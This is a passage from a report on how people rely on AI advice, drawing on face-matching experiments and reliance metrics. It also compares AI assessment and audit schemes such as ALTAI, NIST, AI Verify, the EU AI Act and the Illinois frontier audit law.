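| Switched to right advice, out of 25 | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| Relative AI reliance | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| Stood firm against wrong advice, out of 25 | 20 | 5 | 24 |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 20% | 96% |
| d' for disagreements only | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

The last row follows *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which counts hits and false alarms only where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. In these cases, baseline users could not tell right advice from wrong. They switched to the AI's answer in one case out of five whether it was right or wrong, so their earlier score of 1.00 came entirely from what they already knew. Users of interface B were no better at judging the advice, though they switched in four cases out of five. Only interface C helped people decide when to change their answers.

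The two measures have to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues tested theirs on 200 people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But a score of 72% also means that people switched to wrong advice 28% of the time. They switched to right advice only 30% of the time, so they seem mostly to have stuck with their first answers.

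With explanations, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. This gap was larger than without explanations, though still small. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the change in how people used the advice.

Asking for a first answer makes people think about the question before they see the advice. They may not do this at work, so an experiment could underestimate how readily they follow the system in practice. As an alternative, *Beyond AI advice* describes comparing people who get advice with a separate group who don't. Suppose 60% of the unaided group answer a question correctly, and 80% of the advised group do so after seeing correct advice. The advice could have corrected up to 40% of answers and it corrected 20%, so the hit rate is 50%. This method estimates how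 a group responds, but can't show which individuals changed their minds.

Researchers could apply Schemmer and colleagues' measures to Facewise, since the officers also answered before seeing its advice.

### Where the measures break down

A sensible policy can produce a high over-reliance rate. Schemmer and colleagues discuss a case in which automation is right 99% of the time and a person 50%. If the errors are random, so that nobody could spot them, the person should always accept the answer. The over-reliance rate is then 100% and discrimination is zero, yet the person's trust could be exactly right.

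Trust in a whole system and reliance on a single output are therefore different things to measure. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool needs to know how the tool's accuracy compares with the doctors', while a doctor looking at one scan needs to know whether the tool's answer is likely to be wrong. Wischnewski and colleagues note that when people hand over a task completely, as in some self-driving cars, they can only accept or reject the system as a whole, so researchers have no separate answers to count.

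One-off decisions cause a similar problem. A patient who follows an AI system's advice about an operation may make that decision only once, and researchers can't calculate a rate from one decision. If the operation goes well, the patient may have judged the advice carefully or been lucky. Researchers could study 500 patients who face the same choice, but the result would describe only the group. For a single patient, the best they can do is ask how likely the patient thought the advice was to be right and compare that estimate with how often the system has been right in similar cases.

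Many tasks have no single right answer, so none of these formulas applies directly to results such as the marks that the READIT analysts got for their summaries. Researchers can get round this by planting errors. If they put 10 false statements among 40 true ones in a machine-written summary, they can count how many of each an analyst repeats and calculate d' from the counts. This method covers factual mistakes, but it doesn't measure whether the analyst drew a sensible conclusion or left out something important.

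All these measures also treat every mistake as equally bad. At a border, letting an impostor through is usually worse than delaying an honest traveller. Suppose it is 20 times worse, so that a delay scores 1 and a missed impostor scores 20. The users of interface B made 30 mistakes and the users of interface C made 14. If all 30 of B's mistakes were delays, they score 30 in total. If C's were 13 delays and one missed impostor, they score 33. The border agency should then prefer B, even though C has far better discrimination and accuracy. Researchers therefore have to record which kind of mistake people make and agree beforehand on how much weight to give each kind.

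Finally, people sometimes follow systems they distrust, so researchers assessing whether *trust* is appropriate need to record what people believe about the system as well as what they do.

### What do studies usually measure?

Wischnewski and colleagues found more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. They rejected the others for several reasons, not always because the papers confused trust with calibration. All 96 compared trust with the system's ability in some way, but only 18 measured how far people's reliance departed from the ideal. Sixteen used the Jian questionnaire. Only two of the 96 were about medicine. The researchers had found many more papers on health, but these were often about raising trust regardless of what the system could do.

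More recent studies do measure behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for work published since 2018 and found 729 results. They kept the 22 studies that had objective measures of appropriate reliance, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and another ten used the older method of checking whether participants followed right advice and rejected wrong advice in their final decisions. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Low over-reliance alone is weak evidence of appropriate reliance, since people can achieve it by rejecting nearly everything. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices.

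There is less evidence from settings where mistakes could do serious harm. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) examined six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain situations. Most of them measured trust as an attitude or as willingness to adopt a system, though six studies are too few to represent the field. In one study that exposed people to the AI's errors, their reliance on it fell less than their reported trust. None of the six formally compared people's confidence in a system with how often it was right.

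## Does telling people about an AI system's quality make their trust more accurate?

In experiments that look at right and wrong advice separately, telling people about an AI system's quality usually doesn't make their trust much more accurate. It can make them more or less ready to agree with the system, but it seldom makes them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

A system scores higher on checklists such as MAST if it shows its accuracy, uncertainty and limits. Much of the most relevant evidence on whether this makes trust more accurate comes from face matching, the same task as in the Facewise tests. However, the participants were students, paid volunteers and people recruited online, not security officers.

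### The pull of a bare answer

An AI system's answer affects people even when they know nothing else about the system. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces, asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person, and analysed the answers of 343 people. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", and believed that either a computer or another human had chosen it. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels were unrelated to the correct answers.

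| | No label | Label "same person" | Label "different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "same" when the faces matched | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Said "same" when they did not | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| d' | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Here d' measures how well people told matching faces from different ones, and c measures how reluctant they were to answer "same". The differences in d' were within the margin of error, but the label clearly changed c, as people leaned towards the answer on the label. Averaged over both kinds of pair, people were correct about 7 percentage points more often when the label was correct than when it was wrong.

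Volunteers' stated trust did not predict how much the labels swayed them. Beforehand, 18% said they did not trust other people to identify a person, and 8% said the same about computers. Yet labels from people and computers swayed volunteers almost equally.

A real system is right far more often than these labels were, so leaning towards its answers would usually help. People also find it hard to stop leaning towards advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, describe an earlier experiment in which people did better with right advice than with wrong advice, even when told to ignore it.

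### Stating how accurate the system is

The most obvious thing to disclose about an AI system is its accuracy. In their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues asked 94 people, mostly German students, to match 192 pairs of faces in four blocks. One block had no AI advice. In the other three, participants believed they were using three different algorithms, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy, but all the advice came from a single algorithm that was right 92.7% of the time.

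Participants did significantly better with advice than without it when the stated figure was 95% or unknown. When it was 70%, the improvement was not quite significant (p = .056). The three advice conditions did not differ significantly from one another. The table gives the model's estimates for a typical participant and pair, calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Stated accuracy | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
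|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | about 73% |
| 70% | 94% | about 79% |

If these differences are real, people accepted both right and wrong advice slightly less often from the "70%" algorithm. They missed some right answers and avoided some wrong ones, and the two effects nearly cancel out because right advice was much more common. But neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the right-hand column is especially uncertain because each person saw only three or four wrong answers per block.

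The researchers have since described the effect more firmly. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues cite what appears to be a 2024 version of this work as showing that people followed the AI more when the stated accuracy was high and less when it was low.

The algorithm's real accuracy never changed, so participants who ignored the labels judged it more accurately than those who followed them. The labels' weak effect is therefore not evidence that disclosure failed. Participants may have noticed that the "70%" algorithm agreed with them nearly all the time and discounted the figure. The experiment tests whether a stated figure changes people's trust. To learn whether a *true* figure makes their trust more accurate, researchers would have to vary the real accuracy as well.

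People do seem to learn something about a system's accuracy by using it. In another study that Kokje and colleagues describe, participants used two systems with very different accuracy and relied more on the better one, even when nobody had told them which was better. By Jacovi and Miller's test, that trust was at least partly warranted. But it was not precise, because the same people still did significantly worse when the advice was wrong.

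Experience with a system can also mislead people. The experiment that included an instruction to ignore the advice also had a round in which all the advice was right and participants learned after each pair whether they had been correct. Afterwards, they relied on the system more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. A vendor who demonstrates a product on cases it handles well could have the same effect on a buyer without saying anything false.

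### A score beside each answer

An accuracy figure is the same for every answer, so it can't show which answers are wrong. A score that varies by answer, like the certainty score in Facewise, might help identify them.

Kokje and colleagues' algorithm measures the distance between two faces on a scale from 0 to 1 and classifies them as a match if the distance is 0.40 or less. In the later paper, Kokje and colleagues converted this distance to a similarity rating by subtracting it from 1. A distance of 0.38 becomes 62% similarity and a "match", while 0.42 becomes 58% and a "mismatch". Someone who knows the cut-off is 60% can see that both results were close to it. This helps if most of the algorithm's mistakes are near the cut-off. But if it wrongly matches two brothers at a distance of 0.20, the officer sees 80% similarity, which makes the mistake more convincing.

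Kokje and colleagues tested similarity ratings on 75 people. The ratings made people more certain of their decisions and improved overall performance marginally. The performance gain came only from pairs on which the advice was right, and the ratings did not help people reject wrong advice. This is in principle a small improvement in discrimination, since people followed more right advice and apparently no more wrong advice. But only about 7 in 100 pieces of advice were wrong, so a rise in over-reliance would have been hard to detect. Two earlier face-matching studies found no overall benefit from similarity ratings, although in one of them people's answers were less biased than with a plain "match" or "mismatch".

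People might get more from a rating if they saw it only when they wanted it. In the later paper, Kokje and colleagues gave 77 people the plain advice on every pair and let them ask for the rating in half of the blocks. Participants asked for it on 12% of the pairs where the advice was right and 20% where it was wrong, so they were more suspicious of the wrong advice before they saw any rating.

When participants asked for the rating, they agreed with the AI less and made more mistakes overall. The paper concludes that similarity ratings were "actually detrimental". That conclusion is too strong, because participants chose when to ask, and they probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, where they would have made more mistakes anyway. On the pairs where the AI's advice was wrong, those who asked did best on average, but the difference was not significant.

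### Warnings to be sceptical

Many chatbots display a reminder to check their output. Peters and Scharlau tested a stronger warning in four experiments with 131 people in total. Some participants sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out, and others sorted images into real photographs and AI-generated fakes. They worked alone in the first session and with mock AI advice in the second. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, but its accuracy then fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% before returning to 90%.

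All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but could still make errors. Half also read that human intuition is a useful guide to such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| | Told to be sceptical | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 85% | 86% |
| Followed wrong advice | 44% | 46% |
| Changed their first-session answer to match right advice | 74% | 74% |
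| Changed their first-session answer to match wrong advice | 34% | 35% |

The warning had almost no effect. A more detailed analysis found at most a slight fall in over-reliance, along with a rise in under-reliance. Only one of the four experiments showed the benefit the researchers had expected.

Both groups did distinguish right advice from wrong, though, since they switched to right advice about twice as often as to wrong advice. Part of this difference would have occurred without any advice, because someone who misjudges an image may well get it right later. The rest presumably came from the participants' own view of the images.

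Participants also noticed when the advice got worse, but slowly. Their reported trust did not change substantially when accuracy fell to 75%, and dropped only after accuracy fell further, to 60% and 45%. When the advice improved again, their performance returned to its earlier level but their reported trust stayed low. A trust questionnaire given at the end would have wrongly suggested that participants still relied on the advice less than before.

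Other tests of disclaimers have had mixed results. Peters and Scharlau cite one in which a notice about a language model's limitations, shown before use, did not change people's attitudes to its output. In another, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout reduced over-reliance. They suggest that constant display may make the difference. If so, a warning that appears only in a datasheet is less likely to work.

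### Showing people how the system fails

Telling people about a specific weakness might be more useful than giving them a general warning. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a map of the parts of the image that influenced the score, and a reliability score showing how familiar the image was to the system. Participants rated how far they trusted each assessment and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

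Participants got one of five introductions to the system. The shortest had no examples. Three others added examples in which the system was confident, examples in which it was not, or one of each. The most detailed had one of each and also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could greatly change the system's assessment.

This last introduction had an inconsistent effect compared with the briefest one. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's rating and the system's performance, using six benchmarks. The two groups' calibration differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. On a longer questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, the groups did not differ after the researchers adjusted for people's general tendency to trust AI and other background differences.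 Showing examples of a confident system rather than a hesitant one made no difference to trust or calibration. People's ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what the introduction told them. Participants were assigned one of five sets of cases, and the system did better on some sets than on others. On average, the set accounted for 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, and the introduction for 3%.

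Much of that gap may come from how calibration was measured. Suppose every participant rates their trust at 70, whatever they see. If the system is right on 70% of the cases in one set and 50% in another, the first group's ratings are off by 0 points and the second group's by 20. The set of cases then explains all the variation in calibration, even though nobody has responded to the cases. Trust ratings themselves are a better guide to what people noticed. The set of cases accounted for about 6% of the variation in those ratings and the introduction added about 5%, so the two had similar and rather small effects.

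The experiment also can't show whether disclosing weaknesses changes what people do, because nobody had to diagnose a lesion or decide whether to follow the advice. And participants hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy in their ratings, which all correlated with one another at between 0.87 and 0.93.

### Explanations

Kokje and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations improved people's performance, others in which they made no difference, and others in which they increased over-reliance. One proposed reason for the over-reliance is that the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust advice more, which is consistent with the rule of thumb Liao and Sundar describe. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel review experiment, explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice, but only slightly.

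### Showing the advice later

MAST has no score for the timing of advice, but timing affected people about as much as most of the information above. In the last experiment in their later paper, Kokje and colleagues compared two arrangements with 86 people. In one, the advice appeared with the faces. In the other, people answered first, saw the advice only if the AI disagreed, and could then change their answers.

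The paper reports each outcome as a share of all decisions. The percentages below follow from those shares and the algorithm's 92.5% accuracy.

| Correct decisions | First answer, before advice | Advice shown with the faces | Final answer, advice shown after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs the AI got right | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| Pairs the AI got wrong | 74% | 72% | 62% |
| All pairs | 88% | 92% | 93% |

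The first column shows that people were already 15 percentage points less accurate on the pairs the AI got wrong before they saw any advice, so those pairs were harder. In the experiment on stated accuracy, which used the same algorithm and faces from the same two collections, people did 19.3% better when the advice was right than when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues treat this difference as a failure to dismiss bad advice, but much of it probably arose because the pairs with wrong advice were harder. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both labels to every pair.

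People who answered first and then saw that the AI disagreed could tell good advice from bad quite well, even though nobody had told them how accurate the AI was. They switched to the AI's answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d' of about 1.2 for these disagreements. They could look at the two faces again, and they had probably been less sure of the answers they got wrong.

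Even so, showing the advice later did not significantly change overall accuracy, and it led people to end up with the AI's wrong answer more often. A human check adds little on cases that both the person and the AI find hard. On about a quarter of the AI's mistakes, the person had made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

According to the paper's abstract, delaying advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Whether under-reliance increased depends on which decisions are counted. People who saw correct advice after disagreeing with it unsurprisingly rejected it more often than people who saw it from the start. But as a share of all decisions, rejections of correct advice fell from 5.6% to 4.0% when advice was delayed.

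### Did people who trusted the system do better?

Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment as evidence that people who trust automation more gain more from its advice. The 160 participants matched 82% of the pairs correctly on their own and 91% with help from a simulated system that they knew was right 95% of the time. The 130 who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, and the 30 who did not trust it improved by about 6.

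The trusting group was worse at catching the system's mistakes. On the pairs the system got wrong, both groups were right about 78% of the time without advice. When shown the system's wrong answer, the trusting group was right 53% of the time and the distrusting group 67%. Each person saw only two such mistakes, so these figures are rough. Trust was associated with better results overall because the system was much better than most participants, and agreeing with it more often was bound to help.

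On average, neither group matched the system's own 95% accuracy. Participants could have matched it by accepting every answer without looking at the faces, but an airport officer who did that would add nothing to the system's decisions. Only 15 of the 160 participants corrected both of the system's mistakes and made none of their own.

In the experiments by Peters and Scharlau, people who trusted the AI more gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice, with correlations of almost the same size (0.38 and −0.39). Their overall performance with the AI may have been slightly lower, but the evidence was weak. The advice was right only about 80% of the time across the whole session, so agreeing with it helped less. People who were good at the task may also have noticed more of the AI's errors and so trusted it less.

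More trust can therefore accompany better or worse decisions, depending on how well the system performs and how well its users perform without it. On the difficult pairs in the Facewise test, where the algorithm did little better than chance, a competent officer who trusted it more would probably have made worse decisions.

### From single answers to a score for a whole system

Sorted by their effects on how people used advice, the kinds of information fall into uneven groups.

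| Effect | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| People got better at telling right advice from wrong | None consistently; explanations did this slightly in the hotel review experiment |
| People agreed more readily or less readily | A bare "same" or "different"; possibly a stated accuracy figure |
| Mixed results, or no clear effect | Similarity ratings, warnings to be sceptical, explanations across studies as a whole |
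| Unknown, because the researchers measured ratings and not reliance | Examples of how the system fails |

A checklist score, like the accuracy figure, is the same for every answer the system gives, so an officer can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. At the desk, it can at most change how readily she agrees with the system or prompt her to look harder at all of the faces. The warning to be sceptical was meant to prompt this closer look, but it didn't.

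Changing how readily people agree with a system can still be worthwhile. An officer who is right 80% of the time should defer more to a system that is right 95% of the time than to one that is right 60% of the time, even if she can't spot the errors of either. To do this, she needs a number she can compare with her own record, such as the system's accuracy on pairs like the ones she sees. She can't tell from a MAST total of 27 out of 36 whether the system is better at the job than she is.

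Even a good accuracy figure may be wrong for border checks. The experiments on stated accuracy used equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, while nearly all real travellers match their photographs. In their second experiment, Kokje and colleagues cut the share of non-matching pairs from 50% to 10% and then to 5% without telling the 78 participants. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but participants became considerably more willing to answer "match". They were also less accurate on non-matching pairs than on matching ones throughout. At a border, the non-matching pairs are impostors, who are so rare that errors on them would barely change an overall accuracy figure.

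A score for a whole system could be more useful earlier, when an agency is deciding whether to buy a system and which one to choose. The face-matching experiments didn't test this, because their participants used the advice they were given and never chose between systems.

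## Who checks the answers in other trustworthiness assessments?

In most well-known schemes for assessing AI, the company that built or uses the system answers the questions, and nobody outside it has to check the answers. Outsiders produce public scorecards and audits, but they mostly look at what the company has disclosed or whether it follows its own procedures. There seems to be no published test of whether systems or companies that do well under any of these schemes later perform better or cause less harm.

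Even a demanding question is easy to get credit for if nobody checks the answer, so a buyer comparing scores needs to know who assigned the scores and what evidence they examined.

### Companies that assess themselves

The European list of seven requirements came out in 2019. In 2020, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published a version for self-assessment, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*. It includes sections on accuracy, reliability, explainability and communication. The European Commission describes it as a checklist that guides developers and users of AI through concrete steps.

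The High-Level Expert Group on AI intended the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) for "flexible use", so organisations can pick the parts that suit their system and add their own. That is sensible for a team looking for problems. But two companies can both report completing ALTAI after answering different questions, so a buyer can't use their reports to compare them.

The European Commission says more than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot. Wahl reports that the group then revised the list using interviews, surveys and feedback on best practice. Such feedback can show whether people understand the questions, but not whether systems that did well on the list later worked well.

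The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework covers setting up policies and responsibilities, identifying the risks of a particular use, measuring those risks, and deciding what to do about them. Unlike a MAST total, it doesn't let strengths elsewhere make up for wrong answers, because NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. It also recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who didn't build the system. But the framework gives no score, and NIST doesn't check whether companies that claim to follow it do.

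Singapore's scheme calls for more evidence from companies. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles and now includes generative AI. Each principle has desired outcomes, processes for achieving them, and documents showing that the company carried out those processes. For example, if the outcome is that users understand a system's limits, the process might be to describe those limits and test the description on users, and the evidence would be the description and the test results. The company itself marks on the framework's checklist whether it has completed each process, so it still judges its own evidence.

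The AI Verify Foundation also offers technical tests, which measure how a system behaves. Its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a 2025 pilot in which outsiders did the testing. The foundation and its parent, a Singapore government agency, paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation says more than 30 organisations took part, and the testing ran from March to May. The pilot tested real products, though organisations that volunteer for testing may have better systems than those that don't.

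### Internal control and notified bodies in the EU

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a *high-risk* system, such as one that ranks job applicants, will have to carry out a *conformity assessment* before selling it to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act assigns a procedure called *internal control* to most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration. Under this procedure, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, and no outside body takes part.

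The alternative is review by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality management system. It can also ask for more tests, or run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

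This outside review is mainly for biometric systems, such as a program that picks a wanted person's face out of a crowd. According to the German engineering association VDE, even providers of these systems can use internal control if they have applied the relevant *harmonised standards*, which spell out in technical terms how to meet the law, or similar common specifications. Outside review is compulsory mostly where the provider hasn't fully followed agreed standards or where none exist. Without such standards, the reviewer also has little to measure the system against.

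Products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, go through the procedures in those laws. The program at the passport desk would probably need neither procedure, because the high-risk list leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. There is therefore no record yet of how well either procedure identifies bad systems.

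### Scoring companies from outside

Outsiders can score a company without its permission, but they depend on what it publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Developers earned one point for each of 100 indicators if they disclosed the information it covered. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public documents.

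Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The average score at that stage was about 31 out of 100. Two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time, so the scorers were applying much the same rules. But they read the same documents, so if a company had published something false, both could have given it the point.

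A company earns points for disclosing information, whether good or bad. It can earn one for publishing its evaluation of a model's risks even if the results are alarming. For some indicators, it earns the point by explaining that it doesn't have the figure and naming the company that does. That is reasonable for an index of transparency, but IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that its model works well.

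The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into their disclosures. After seeing their first results, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points to about 41. Participation has also fallen. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

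The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator counted within its domain. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+.

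Four of the 37 indicators are results on outside safety benchmarks, so some of the evidence concerns what models do. Others have less to do with how safe a model is, such as whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Readers can't tell how much these indicators affected the grades, because the reviewers could weight them as they liked and their individual grades are confidential.

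The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the index's scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. The reviewers considered serious incidents involving each company's products, so testing the grades against the same incidents would be circular.

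### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires outside audits of the largest AI developers. Similar laws in California and New York don't require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law covers *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley (2026).

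These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

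Much of what the auditor checks is a safety framework that the developer writes. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists subjects that the framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and outside evaluations, but a developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less on those subjects. A hospital considering the model for diagnosis would also learn little from the audit, because the law is about catastrophic risks, not everyday accuracy.

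### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who answers | What evidence an answer needs | Who verifies it | Tested against later performance or harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | The organisation building or using the system | Its own answers | Nobody outside | No published test; the pilot gathered feedback on the list |
| NIST framework | The organisation | Its own records and measurements | Nobody, unless it invites an assessor | No published test; there is no score to test |
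| AI Verify | The company | Documents for each process, with optional technical tests | The company, or a testing firm in the 2025 pilot | No published test |
| EU Act, internal control | The provider | Quality management and technical documentation | The provider | Not yet in force |
| EU Act, notified body | The provider | The same, with further tests if needed | The notified body | Not yet in force |
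| Foundation Model Transparency Index | The company, or the index team | A disclosure that meets the indicator's rules | Two scorers, who judge whether the disclosure is sufficient | No published test; the team measured agreement between scorers |
| AI Safety Index | The institute, with a company survey | Public documents, benchmarks, news and survey replies | Seven reviewers, who can't verify company claims | No published test; past incidents already affect the grades |
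| Illinois audit | The developer | Evidence of compliance and of internal controls | An auditor the developer hires | Audits begin in 2028 |

### Following one claim through three checks

Suppose a checklist for the passport program includes the item "The system states its uncertainty."

When a developer answers "yes" in a self-assessment and attaches a screenshot of a certainty score, a reader can conclude that the program displays a score, since a buyer would soon notice if it didn't. But the reader can't tell from the answer whether the score is reliable.

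In a technical test, someone runs the program on 2,000 pairs of photographs with known answers and counts how many of the program's answers are right at each level of certainty. The results below are invented.

| Average certainty shown | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,200 | 1,128 | 94% |
| 85% | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 70% | 300 | 165 | 55% |

High scores are roughly accurate, but answers shown with 70% certainty are right only slightly more than half the time. With 300 answers in the bottom row, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap.

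The conclusion applies only to this version of the program and to photographs like these. If the top row includes 100 pairs of siblings and the program got only 60 of them right, it would have got 97% of the other pairs in that row right, and the average would not show its serious weakness with siblings.

The conclusions a reader can draw from an outside audit depend on what the auditor had to check. If the auditor had to confirm that the developer follows its written procedure for displaying uncertainty, the program could pass despite the bottom row. The reader would then know that staff follow the procedure.

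If the auditor's task was to check the test results, the reader learns what the table shows and has less need to trust the developer. Some doubt remains, because an audit can miss errors. If 6% of 2,000 records are wrong, an auditor who rechecks 50 of them at random will find no mistakes about one time in 20. An audit can also make a vague claim more believable without making it more informative.

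### The case for self-assessment

Outside assessment is slow and expensive. The 2025 transparency index took Wan and colleagues a year, and it covered only 13 companies and only what they disclosed. By contrast, a small developer can go through ALTAI and pay only for its staff's time. The EU's 2026 amendments also simplify documentation duties for small and some medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

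Developers also know things that outsiders can't easily find out. The Future of Life Institute couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Outsiders also overlook some public information. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the same kinds of public sources as their own team. For each company, the agent found information that the team hadn't on 8 to 17 indicators, and missed information that the team had found on 4 to 16.

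Another advantage of self-assessment is that a team can do it before the system is built, when adding a way to flag doubtful answers may take a few days' work. An auditor who finds that feature missing from a finished product may force an expensive redesign, or write a recommendation that nobody follows.

Self-assessment probably works best for this purpose when nobody outside the team sees the answers. A team that fills in a checklist only for itself gains nothing by exaggerating, so it can admit that the certainty score is unreliable. But a buyer can't use answers that are kept private.

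### What limits an audit

An auditor can check only what the company lets them see. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reviews earlier efforts to score AI companies and concludes that all of them were limited by how little outsiders can see of companies' internal practices. The Illinois law is meant to address this by setting rules on auditors' access. Few developers seem to have invited much scrutiny voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated them on whether they involve external auditors. The ratings ranged from 0% to 90%, and more than half were 25% or below.

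Auditors may also have a financial reason to be lenient. An Illinois developer will choose and pay its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, summarises the Illinois law as forbidding auditors to have a financial interest in the developer, but a ban on owning shares would not remove the wish to keep a client. In the EU, the provider can generally choose any notified body, so a lenient one might attract more business.

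When a biometric system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs outside review, the EU makes an exception and doesn't let the provider choose the reviewer. A public supervisory authority acts as the notified body instead. Publishing the auditor's ties to the company is a milder remedy. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their outside evaluators had financial or governance ties to them or depended on them commercially.

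Auditors also need an agreed standard. Two auditors who test the passport program on the same photographs should get nearly the same error rate, but they could easily disagree about whether its explanations are clear enough. A developer who can choose between them then has a reason to hire the one who is easier to satisfy.

Finally, systems change between audits, so a yearly audit in January won't catch a faulty update in February. Under the EU Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. This helps when people know a change is important. But the faulty update at the passport desk left the screen unchanged, and nobody would notice an update like that without measuring accuracy.

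## What validation should a checklist pass before people rely on it?

Before buyers rely on a checklist, somebody should show that systems with high scores go on to make fewer errors and do less harm than systems with low scores. Nobody has shown this for MAST. Tests that are easier to run should come first, since a checklist that fails them is unlikely to predict anything.

### Why agreement with trust questionnaires is not enough

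Psychologists have faced this problem with personality tests. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so a test of it is harder to check than a spelling test, which can be compared with how well people spell. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test of such a property, which it calls a *construct*. Researchers first state how they think the construct relates to other things. They then predict what the test should and should not agree with, and collect data to check the predictions.

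In one hypothetical example, scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If patients with anxiety disorders score higher than other people, and scores are unrelated to career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

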